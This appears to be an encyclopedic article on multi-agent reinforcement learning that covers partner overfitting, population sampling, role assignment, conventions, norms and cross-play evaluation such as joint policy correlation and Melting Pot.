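# Population-based training and random role assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

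## Agents, partners, roles, conventions and norms

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The other agents are adjusting too, so how well a behaviour works for one agent depends on what the others have learned to do. Researchers use the method to build game-playing programs and partners for human players, and to simulate how groups develop shared ways of behaving.

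Agents that learn together often play well with one another but badly with anyone else, a failure known as partner overfitting. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) documents this failure in a cooperative cooking game. Its agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. One common remedy is to draw the players for each episode (one complete play of the game) at random from a population. Another is to shuffle which player takes which role in each episode. Either remedy may also change the conventions and norms the agents develop.

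### Games, policies and returns

The standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. At each step, every player observes part of the game's state and picks an action. The players' joint action and chance determine the next state and each player's reward. For example, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) places 24 players in a grid-world orchard. Each player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, chooses from twelve actions (moving, turning, replanting berries in one of five colours, zapping other players), and earns reward by eating ripe berries.

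A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In the orchard it was 0.99, so a berry eaten a hundred steps later was worth about 37 per cent as much as one eaten immediately.

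An agent's best response to the others is the policy that gives it the highest expected return while their policies stay fixed. If every agent plays a best response to the rest, the group is in a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A game can have several equilibria, and some of them may be bad for every agent.

Two very small games will be useful later. Each lasts a single step, so the return is the payoff. In the passing game, two people approach each other in a corridor, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. Both get 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise.

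| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The narrow passage has room for only one player at a time. One player stands at the east end and one at the west end, and each either goes or yields. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 2 and the one who yields gets 1. If both go or both yield, each gets 0. The east player's payoff comes first in each cell.

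| | West goes | West yields |
|---|---|---|
| East goes | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| East yields | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both payoff patterns are old, and both appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). In one example, two friends choose a restaurant without being able to confer. In the other, two callers have lost their connection, and each hopes the other will ring back and pay. The corridor is a stock example in the training literature. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain that a good partner has to switch to whichever side the human clearly prefers.

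### Who plays, and in which role

Call a list of which agent takes which role in an episode a line-up. A training schedule is then a probability distribution over line-ups. If m(L) is the probability of line-up L, and R(π, L) is the return that an agent with policy π can expect in it, the agent learns to raise

J(π) = Σ m(L) · R(π, L),

where the sum runs over all the line-ups that include it. This is just the agent's average return over the partners and roles that the schedule deals it. A line-up with probability zero drops out of the sum, so training puts no direct pressure on how the agent would behave there. Strangers sit in exactly those line-ups.

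In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play the team game Capture the Flag. Their objective was an average over randomly generated maps and over teammates and opponents drawn from a population of 30. A matchmaking rule favoured players of similar skill, so that the outcome of each match would be uncertain enough to learn from.

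A schedule determines whether partners are fixed or sampled and, independently, whether roles are fixed or random. The combinations below are for the narrow passage with up to four agents, A to D.

| | Fixed roles | Random roles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners | A is always East and B always West (one line-up) | A and B always meet, and a coin decides who is East (two line-ups, probability 1/2 each) |
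| Sampled partners | A or B is East, C or D is West (four line-ups, 1/4 each) | Any two of the four meet, either way round (twelve line-ups, 1/12 each) |

With sampled partners and fixed roles, A never plays with B and never trains as West. With a fixed partner and random roles, A learns to play both ends of the passage, but only with B. In self-play, an agent's partners are present or past copies of itself, so one network trains in both roles, but only with policies from its own training.

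Role is easily confused with type and identity. A role is a position in the game with its own actions, information or payoffs, such as East, West, speaker or listener, and an agent may hold it for only one episode. A type is a lasting trait of the agent. Identity is which agent it is, meaning a particular network with its own weights and training history.

The orchard game separates role, type and identity clearly. All 24 places had the same actions and the same kind of view, so there was in effect one role. Taste was a type, since a player got 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In most of their experiments, Köster and colleagues assigned each of 24 networks permanently to one player, so the same networks played together in every episode. In one variant they trained only twelve networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow, and filled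 the 24 places each episode by drawing from the twelve with replacement. This variant had twelve identities and four types, and one network could occupy several places at once. Sampling changed the balance of interests in the game as well as which networks played. Networks that preferred red filled ten places on average, but could fill sixteen in some episodes.

Random role assignment doesn't have this side effect, because an agent that likes red berries still likes them after its role changes. Identity matters instead because a policy can hold a separate arrangement for each partner only if agents can recognise one another. Otherwise, it has to play the same way with all of them.

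### What "population-based training" means

The phrase has a narrow sense and a loose one, and papers on coordination use both.

In the narrow sense, population-based training (PBT) is a method for tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, while it runs. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many networks in parallel, each with its own settings, and periodically measure their performance. Once a network has trained for long enough since its last change, an "exploit" step lets it copy the weights and settings of a stronger network if it is performing poorly. An "explore" step then perturbs the copied settings or draws new ones, and training continues. The population is a pool of candidate networks that don't need to interact. The paper applies the method to game-playing agents and image generation, and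 also to English-to-German translation, where the translation model has no partner to coordinate with.

In the loose sense, population-based training is any training within a population. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses the term for a procedure that first trains a varied population and then trains one agent with it, and it lists PBT as a separate baseline. The Capture the Flag agents were trained with population-based training in both senses. They drew their teammates and opponents from the population, and PBT in the narrow sense replaced the weaker members with mutated copies of better ones.

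When population-based training copies one member's weights over another's, both members end up with the same conventions, such as how to pass each other in a corridor. Selection can therefore remove a workable convention when it replaces the network that used it. A fixed population, whose membership does not change during training, avoids this pressure.

A fixed population can be co-learning or frozen, and Strouse and colleagues compared the two directly. In the co-learning kind, which they call population play, 32 agents learn at the same time through random pairings. Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses a frozen population. They first train 32 agents separately in self-play, varying only the random starting weights, and save each at three points: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then freeze all the saved agents and train one new agent as a best response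 to the whole collection.

When all agents are learning, they adapt to each other. If A tends to go left and B tends to go right, either can switch, and the population can converge on one convention. Strouse and colleagues note that in games with a common payoff, population play encourages agents to play alike. Frozen partners don't adapt, so a new agent training with them has to learn to play with both those that go left and those that go right, and the pool keeps the conventions it started with.

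Researchers still train agents against ready-made pools of partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) draws one of 16 self-play partners uniformly in each episode and keeps a separate population for testing. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that distinct conventions had formed in its pool of self-play partners and trained a cooperating agent on them.

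### Conventions

Most later work on convention starts from a definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1969. Take a situation that keeps recurring in some population, such as meeting an oncoming car, and a regularity in what people do there, such as keeping right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the regularity is a convention if the following hold:

1. Everyone keeps right.
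2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. People rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Provided that at most one driver fails to keep right, everyone would rather that nobody did.
5. The same would be true of some incompatible regularity, here keeping left, if people were following that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause distinguishes a convention from a mere Nash equilibrium, in which no driver has a reason to switch sides of the road alone, by requiring that each driver also want the others not to switch. The fifth clause captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary.

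On a strict reading, Lewis's definition of convention requires common knowledge. A neural network that has learned from reward alone to keep right need not have beliefs about what other networks know, so it would take part in no conventions. Philosophers have had their own reasons for loosening the definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both attack the common-knowledge condition. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language, yet their language is surely conventional. For Burge, the language is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident and people could, with similar effort, have learned another that did the same job. His account applies fairly easily to trained networks. A convention, then, is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, kept up because others follow it.

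Köster and colleagues measure how conventional a group's behaviour is by comparing the berries it plants with those it would plant if every player planted only its favourite colour. If 11, 5, 4 and 4 players favour the four colours, the proportions without coordination would be about 46, 21, 17 and 17 per cent. The further the real proportions are from these, the more conventional the group's behaviour. This measure works only where tastes conflict. It can't be used in the passing game because nobody there prefers a side, so there is no taste-driven outcome to compare with.

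### Norms

A driver who abandons the convention of keeping right is likely to regret it even if nobody punishes him. Norms matter most where an agent gains by deviating from what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

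In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it if they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough others think one ought to follow it and may punish those who don't. A convention needs only the empirical expectation. For people who accept a norm of cooperation and whose expectations are met, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. If they see others defect, they may go back to defecting too. On this account, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it, and it doesn't require punishment, because the normative expectation is enough for some people.

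Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, emphasise behaviour that an outsider could observe. They define social norms as a community's shared evaluations of conduct as good or bad, and in their account a normative order exists when conduct follows those evaluations in equilibrium. In their model of one seller and two buyers, only a boycott by both buyers can stop the seller from cheating. But the buyers have different private views of what counts as cheating, so they need a common classification to know when to act together. A normative order therefore consists of a classification of behaviour and a means of enforcing it, and the enforcement need not come from a state. Their earlier *What is Law?* (2012) shows that collective punishment by ordinary members can be enough to deter wrongdoing.

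Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach those who depart from them. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency is not part of what a convention is, since a group could follow a convention without anyone ever minding a breach. Her point is a reason to distinguish the two terms and reserve "norm" for a shared classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, backed by sanctions.

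This follows Hadfield and Weingast more closely than Bicchieri. It leaves out the unenforced norms that she allows, but it is more practical for simulated agents. An experimenter can record who punishes whom and for what, whereas it is much harder to establish what a network expects others to think it ought to do. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the environment supplies the classification by marking any agent that eats a forbidden berry, and the agents learn whether to punish and whether to comply. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent also learns the classification, from a public record of past punishments. That paper uses the simplest kind of training schedule, in which every agent controls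 exactly one player in every episode.

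## Overfitting to a fixed partner and how it is measured

An agent has overfitted to its partners if it earns more with them than with strangers who are just as good at the game. To put a number on this, take the training schedule m, which gives each line-up its probability in training, and add a second distribution q over line-ups in which competent strangers fill the other places. Then

gap(π) = Σ m(L) · R(π, L) − Σ q(L) · R(π, L).

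Overfitting to a fixed partner is measured as the difference between an agent's average return in training and its average return with competent strangers. A stranger counts as competent if it does about as well with its own training partners as the agent does with its own. Without that condition, any agent would look overfitted when paired with a partner that couldn't play. The rules, the map and the agent's role have to stay the same in both measurements, or the difference will also reflect those changes.

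Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar situations. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents trained together practise only in the situations they create together. A new partner leads the team into different situations, and neural networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those they trained on. But a gap can also arise in a familiar situation if the partner follows a different convention, which is the only possible cause in the passing game.

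### Left, right and 1/K

Suppose a researcher trains many agents by self-play in the passing game (1 each for choosing the same side, 0 otherwise) and changes only the random seed between runs, the number from which the computer generates its random draws. The game favours neither side, so training reinforces whichever side happens to earn more reward in the early episodes. Some agents learn to keep left and others to keep right, but each scores 1 with a copy of itself.

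Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. Two such agents match if both keep left (probability 1/4) or both keep right (another 1/4), so the average score is 0.5. With K equally good and equally likely conventions, the average is K × (1/K)² = 1/K, and the gap from self-play is 1 − 1/K. If a run instead settles on convention k with probability pₖ, the average is Σ pₖ². A training method that produced left-keepers nine times out of ten would score 0.82, although each agent would still follow only one convention. A good cross-play score may therefore only mean that the method usually picks the same convention.

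The 1/K formula assumes that mismatched conventions earn nothing and never partly agree. Ni and colleagues use a 16-round signalling game where neither assumption holds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob sees the action and guesses the number. A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and either player can bail out for 0. There are 24 codes that give each number its own action, and a pair that shares a code can earn 16 points. If the players' codes are random and Bob never revises his, then on average he guesses right a quarter of the time and the pair loses 8 points. But Bob learns the true number after every round, so he could avoid most of this loss by bailing out until he had seen enough of Alice's code.

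### Overfitted, or following a local custom?

By the definition, whether an agent that keeps left has a defect depends on q. If all the strangers keep left too, the gap is zero. If they split evenly, the gap is 0.5, but no policy could do better against them, because a single meeting gives no evidence about the stranger's side. Always left, always right and a coin flip all average 0.5, so it would be odd to call the gap a defect in the agent.

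Suppose the same two agents meet ten times in an episode. With strangers who never change sides, an agent that always keeps left averages 5 points. An agent that starts on the left and then copies the stranger's last move averages 9.5, because it loses only the first meeting, and only half the time. The rigid agent misses 4.5 points that it could have earned by adapting, and it seems fair to call this loss overfitting. Even the adaptive agent loses the remaining half-point on average, because it can't know which side a stranger keeps to before they first meet. On this view, keeping left with training partners is a convention, and an agent is overfitted if it still keeps left with partners who clearly keep right.

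Copying doesn't always work, though. Two agents that copy each other and start on opposite sides will swap sides at every meeting and score 0 for the whole episode.

### Problems that look similar

When several agents learn at once, each faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing. This non-stationarity makes training harder. Partner overfitting can persist after all the agents have stopped learning, and an agent can overfit even to a single frozen partner.

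*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) helps to separate the effect of a changing partner from the effect of mutual adaptation. In one condition, the partner learned from the episodes it played with the agent under study. In the other, it learned just as much, but from a parallel copy of the world, so it kept changing without adapting to that agent. In a long navigation task, agents trained with one learning rule completed the task with unfamiliar partners 46 per cent of the time after the first kind of training and 56 per cent after the second. Since the partner changed in both conditions, mutual adaptation caused the harm in that task. But in a flocking task where agents shelter one another from the wind, the same rule learned far worse without mutual adaptation.

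Agents also overfit to maps. An agent that has memorised one kitchen's layout may fail in another, even with its usual partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* treats new kitchens and new partners as separate challenges and trains its cooperating agent on random draws of both.

Exploitability is different again. It concerns how much an opponent could gain by choosing the best possible reply to a policy. A common measure, NashConv, adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

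NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where uᵢ is player i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. For two agents that both keep left, NashConv is 0, yet each will collide with every stranger who keeps right. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain return against anybody, so low exploitability also protects against strangers. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee.

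Programs that play competitive games can overfit to their training opponents if their strategies fall short of equilibrium. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) compares several methods that use language models to evolve game strategies. One method's strategies won 78 per cent of the time against the five opponents used in training and 34 per cent against five new ones.

### Joint policy correlation

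Researchers at DeepMind gave the problem a standard measurement in 2017. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied independent learners, which treat the other players as just another part of the environment. Their measure, joint policy correlation, works as follows for two players:

1. Run the same training experiment D times, changing only the seed. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2.
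2. Pair player 1 from run i with player 2 from run j, for every i and j, and let them play 100 episodes. Enter the average of their summed returns in row i, column j of a table.
3. Average the diagonal entries, where the two policies trained together, to get D̄. Average all the others to get Ō.
4. Compute the proportional loss, R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄.

In the passing game, D̄ would be 2, Ō would be 1 on average, and the loss would be 50 per cent. Lanctot and colleagues used small grid worlds that each player sees from its own position. In laser tag, a player scores by hitting the other twice with a beam; in gathering, players collect apples; and in pathfind, both players score when both have reached their destinations.

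| Game and map | Trained together (D̄) | Trained apart (Ō) | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The averages for small3 actually imply a loss of 60.7 per cent. The paper gives 62.5.)

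The loss in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as players saw a smaller part of the map at once. The other two games showed almost no loss, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate. On the largest laser-tag map, Lanctot and colleagues cut the loss to 15.0 per cent by training each policy against a mixture of other policies.

The laser-tag figures are imperfect evidence about cooperation because only the tagger's score changes, so the summed return is just the number of successful tags. Fewer tags between agents that did not train together could mean that they tag poorly or evade well. The matrix still shows that how agents play depends heavily on which partners they trained with.

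Adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio, even though it leaves the game unchanged. In the passing game, adding 1 lowers the loss from 50 to 25 per cent. Agents that learned nothing would also show no loss, so researchers should always report the diagonal average alongside the ratio.

### Cross-play matrices today

Researchers still use much the same table. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trains agents independently, stops all learning, and reports the average return of every pair. Ni and colleagues write the score for two runs A and B as

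½ [J(π¹_A, π²_B) + J(π¹_B, π²_A)],

where J is the team's expected return and the raised number is the player's position. Each policy stays in the position it trained for. An agent that has only ever played East in the narrow passage will therefore meet new partners in this test but never a new role.

An average can also hide the pattern of failures. If ten runs of the passing game produce five left-keepers and five right-keepers, 40 of the 90 off-diagonal cells contain a 1 and 50 contain a 0, for an average of 0.44. A game in which every pair half-succeeded could give the same average. Ni and colleagues examine individual cells by dividing the cross-play return for each pair of runs by the return the two teams get with their own partners. Runs with compatible conventions score close to 1 and can be grouped together.

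Some recent gaps are very large. Luo and Li tested agents in Overcooked, the cooking game in which Carroll and colleagues documented partner overfitting. Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, scored 18.49 with their own partners and 2.99 with ten partners they had not trained with. Before training, they had averaged about 12.8 with the same ten, so training made them worse at working with new partners. Luo and Li attribute much of this decline to collisions, because the trained agents and their new partners blocked each other 28 per cent of the time.

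Luo and Li also check where a team's progress comes from by swapping trained and untrained players. If F is the agent, P its partner, and the subscripts 0 and T mark the start and end of training, the agent's own contribution is J(F_T, P_0) − J(F_0, P_0). In one short navigation experiment, the team improved by 1.066, while the agent's own contribution was −0.119. An untrained partner is not a competent stranger, so this comparison is weak evidence about the gap itself, but it does show that a rising team score can be a misleading measure of the agent's own progress.

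Agents trained in separate runs can still work well together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper on simulated traffic, agents from five seeds did about as well in cross-play as in self-play, both when they moved from Boston to Singapore and in the other direction. Perhaps roads and lanes leave fewer arbitrary choices than an empty corridor does. Cross-play between runs of one method can't rule out a habit that all the runs share, so some researchers pair agents trained by different algorithms.

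### Melting Pot

Another way to measure overfitting is to test agents with players that were built in advance and kept out of training. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, does this for a wide range of games. The physical part of each game (the map, the objects and the rules) is called the substrate, and agents may train on it without limit. A test scenario then adds a background population of players whom the agents have never met. The score is the average return of the agents under test, called the focal players, and excludes the background players' returns.

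In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the background players, so the test is whether their conventions survive when a few newcomers join. In visitor mode, the focal players are the minority and may have to adapt. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In two of these scenarios, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players in an orchard. The background players tend to plant red in the first scenario and green in the second. An agent that always plants red can look well adjusted in the first, so only the second shows whether it can follow the other players' convention.

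A third mode fills every place with copies of one policy. In a chemistry game, agents trained with one algorithm did well in the other tests but badly in this one, because some had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others for the rest. Melting Pot is designed to penalise such specialists by drawing each focal player independently, so that a team can't assign roles in advance.

The 2022 version added explicit roles. A scenario fixes how many players hold each role, which the agents' designers don't know in advance. In Agapiou and colleagues' baseline experiments, every agent kept the same role throughout training and only its player number changed between episodes. The experiments therefore tested agents with new partners in a familiar role, and provide little evidence about agents that have to change roles.

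To make the background players, the researchers decide what behaviour they want, train bots with rewards for it, and check the results in 10 to 30 episodes. For more complicated behaviour, they chain trained skills together with a short script. For example, one bot cleans a polluted river only if others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues found that many agents scored high in training but low in testing. In the stag hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if the other player cooperates too, some agents trained on a shared group reward did as well in training as self-interested ones but scored close to random play in the tests. Because they had met only cooperators, they had no defence against defectors. Their low test scores reflect both overfitting and exploitability, and the score alone can't separate the two.

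The scores also need careful interpretation because Melting Pot rescales them so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The best is usually an agent trained directly on the test scenario, and the worst is usually one that acts at random. In a game called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, though none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent came first because it stayed out of the way of competent partners, while the trained agents interfered with them. Luo and Li's untrained cooks may have had the same advantage.

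### The Melting Pot contest

In 2023 the suite was used for an open contest that drew more than 600 participants. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used four substrates and 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight teams beat the best published baseline. The winner wrote its policies by hand, with separate rules for each substrate.

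In Territory: Rooms, players claim walls for reward and can eliminate one another. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning entry's agents began each episode with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the routine as a stranger and tried to get within range and attack it. Another team planned to mark its own agents in the orchard by turning them blue, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue, noticed on the last day, and did poorly there.

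The contest therefore rewarded agents for recognising one another, although it was meant to test cooperation with strangers. Only focal returns counted, so harming the background players did not lower a team's score, and teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that hand-written policies had exploited this loophole more than learned ones. They wanted future contests to rank teams on each substrate separately and to use several measures of social welfare. They also suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the 22 that teams could practise on.

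A later reanalysis gives more reason to doubt that the ranking measures cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the organisers' labels for the social abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention, to estimate how likely each entry was to have each of seven abilities. The top entries did better than the others mainly in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at following conventions and at reciprocity. The estimates are rough, since some abilities mattered in only a handful of scenarios and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly, but they fit what the organisers saw in the videos.

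The successor contest, held in 2024, moved from grid worlds to a text-based simulator with language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on it. The contest again tested whether agents can find mutual gains with various unfamiliar partners, and now also across a range of social situations.

### Who counts as a fair stranger

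All of these scores depend on the choice of q. Luo and Li's ten unfamiliar partners varied in skill, and training lowered MAPPO's average score with them by 9.81 points. With only the competent scripted partners, the same agents' average score fell by 51.98 points.

Competence is also hard to establish, because a low score does not show whether an agent made a convention error or misjudged what its partner can do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may have a plan for dividing the work, or may be unable to lift the object. If the robot waits for help, it makes a convention error in the first case and misjudges the person's ability in the second.

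How researchers produce test partners can affect an agent's results, even when all the partners are competent. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, split the controls of a simulated lunar lander so that one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters. They trained agents with several kinds of partners, including ordinary self-play agents and agents with human-like reaction delays and limits on perception, then tested them with new partners. In preliminary results, agents trained with the human-like partners matched the strongest alternatives and were the only ones whose performance didn't depend on how the researchers had generated the test partners. Testing with different partners could therefore have led to a different conclusion about the other agents.

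Researchers often use cross-play scores to estimate how well agents will perform with people. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study to test this practice by comparing how the same agents rank in cross-play and with human players.

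## Sampling partners from a fixed population

The simplest way to stop an agent from overfitting to one partner is to keep changing the partner. Take a two-player game and a fixed population of N agents, and draw two of them at random before each episode. If every agent is equally likely to come up, agent i learns to raise

J(πᵢ) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ R(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 agents. Training nudges the weights of the agent's network in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Because J is an average, its gradient is an average too:

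∇J(πᵢ) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ∇R(πᵢ, πⱼ).

Now suppose that some habit earns b extra points with one partner and loses c points with each of the others. If the agent always plays with that one partner, the habit is worth b per episode. With sampled partners it is worth

[b − (N − 2)c] / (N − 1).

In a population of 12, this is (b − 10c)/11, so training reinforces the habit only if b is more than ten times c. If the habit doesn't reduce reward with the other partners, training still reinforces it, but the signal shrinks to b/11. Sampling therefore strongly discourages habits that interfere with other partners, but only slows the learning of harmless ones.

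### Six pairs or one pool

In the passing game, two players score 1 each if they keep to the same side. If 12 agents train in six fixed pairs, each pair settles on left or right with equal probability, so all six pairs settle on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. Otherwise, some agents that never collide with their own partner will collide with agents from other pairs.

Suppose instead that the researcher re-pairs the agents at random before every episode. Each agent now has 11 possible partners. If k of them keep left, then keeping left earns k/11 on average and keeping right earns (11 − k)/11. Because 11 is odd, these averages can't be equal, and an agent always earns more on average by keeping to the same side as most of the others. If the 12 agents are split seven to five, all of them do better on the larger side, so the group drifts towards agreement.

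If the population is evenly split, each left-keeper faces five left-keepers and six right-keepers and would do better on the right, while each right-keeper would do better on the left. If they all switched at once, they would be evenly split again. In practice they learn gradually and from different random episodes, so a few switch first and break the tie. This may take a while, because the advantage of switching is only 1/11 of a point.

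### Larger line-ups

Any two agents in a population play together much more often when each episode has many players. The berry-taboo study by Köster and colleagues, for example, drew eight of 12 learners for each episode. All eight players have the same role, so a line-up is a set of eight agents, and there are 495 possible line-ups. Each agent appears in 330 of them, and any given co-player is present in 210 of those 330, or 7/11.

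| Number of particular co-players a habit depends on | Share of the agent's episodes in which all are present |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7/11 (64%) |
| 2 | 21/55 (38%) |
| 3 | 7/33 (21%) |
| 4 | 7/66 (11%) |
| 7 | 1/330 (0.3%) |

When eight players are drawn at random from a population of 12 agents, an arrangement that needs one exact group of eight can almost never help. An arrangement between two agents can be used in nearly two thirds of each agent's episodes, compared with one in 11 when the same 12 agents play in pairs. With n players drawn from N agents, two given agents meet in (n − 1)/(N − 1) of each one's episodes, so an eight-player game would need a population of 78 to bring that share down to one in 11.

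### The case for sampling, premise by premise

The usual argument for sampling goes roughly as follows:

1. Training improves an agent's play only with the partners it meets.
2. Partners drawn from a population differ from one another.
3. At the start of an episode, the agent can't tell which partner it has drawn.
4. So the agent has to learn either one way of playing that works with all of them, or a way of adapting during the episode.

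The hope is that whatever works across the population will also work with strangers.

A policy learned with one partner sometimes works well with strangers too, and sampling from a larger population then brings no improvement. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained co-learning populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games and tested them in cross-play. Population size had no effect in two of the games, where agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did as well as agents from populations of eight. One was HarvestPatch, in which six players pick apples that stop growing back if the group picks too many. The other was Traffic Navigation, in which eight players try to reach their goals without colliding.

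To test whether sampled partners differ, McKee and colleagues measured "expected action variation", roughly the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population take different actions in the same state. It rose with population size in all four games, although nothing in the training rewarded variety. The measure also counts randomness within each policy and differences that don't affect the outcome, such as a choice between two equally short routes. A population could therefore score high while following a single convention.

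Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that the benefit of training with a population disappears if the partners all play alike. They tested several methods in a one-step game with 50 actions per player. With a population of two, every method did well in self-play and much worse in cross-play. Their own method's cross-play performance recovered as they enlarged the population, but the method also rewards members for acting differently, so the result doesn't show that a larger population is enough on its own.

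The assumption that partners are indistinguishable is important because if the 12 agents in the corridor have name tags, each of the 66 possible pairs can settle on its own side. The probability that all the pairs agree is then 1 in 2⁶⁵, compared with 1 in 32 for the fixed pairs. Agents can also identify one another by behaviour, like those in the Melting Pot contest entry, which recognised one another by an opening routine. In a small population, a partner's first few moves may be enough to identify it, and the agent can then use a reply it has memorised for that partner. This looks like adaptation, but it may be no use with an unfamiliar partner.

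Even if the first three premises hold, the agent may not learn to adapt. A fixed compromise is often easier to learn, since adaptation takes memory and several distinct ways of playing. In their 16-round signalling game, Ni and colleagues compared a single Bob trained with the whole pool of Alices to a set of specialist Bobs, with one picked to suit the Alice at hand. With a small pool, the two approaches did about equally well. As the pool grew, the single Bob had more reason to adapt, but adapting also became harder to learn, and it fell behind the specialists and settled into a static compromise.

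The Alices in that argument were frozen. If the partners are learning too, they can all come to play the same way, and then the agent needs neither a compromise nor the ability to adapt.

### Training a co-learning population

The training loop that McKee and colleagues used is typical:

1. Create N networks.
2. For each episode, choose a level and draw as many agents as the game has places.
3. Play the episode and send each agent's experience to its own learning process.
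4. Update each network from its own experience only.
5. Repeat until rewards level off, then stop learning and run the tests.

Some researchers draw agents with replacement, so an agent can be paired with a copy of itself. In a two-player game with a population of two, this happens in half of an agent's encounters. Other researchers draw without replacement, which prevents this.

Population-based training in the narrow sense adds a second, slower loop that replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. The Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues are the best-known example. To set up a match, the program picked one of the 30 agents at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. If P is the first agent's estimated probability of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw was proportional to

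exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

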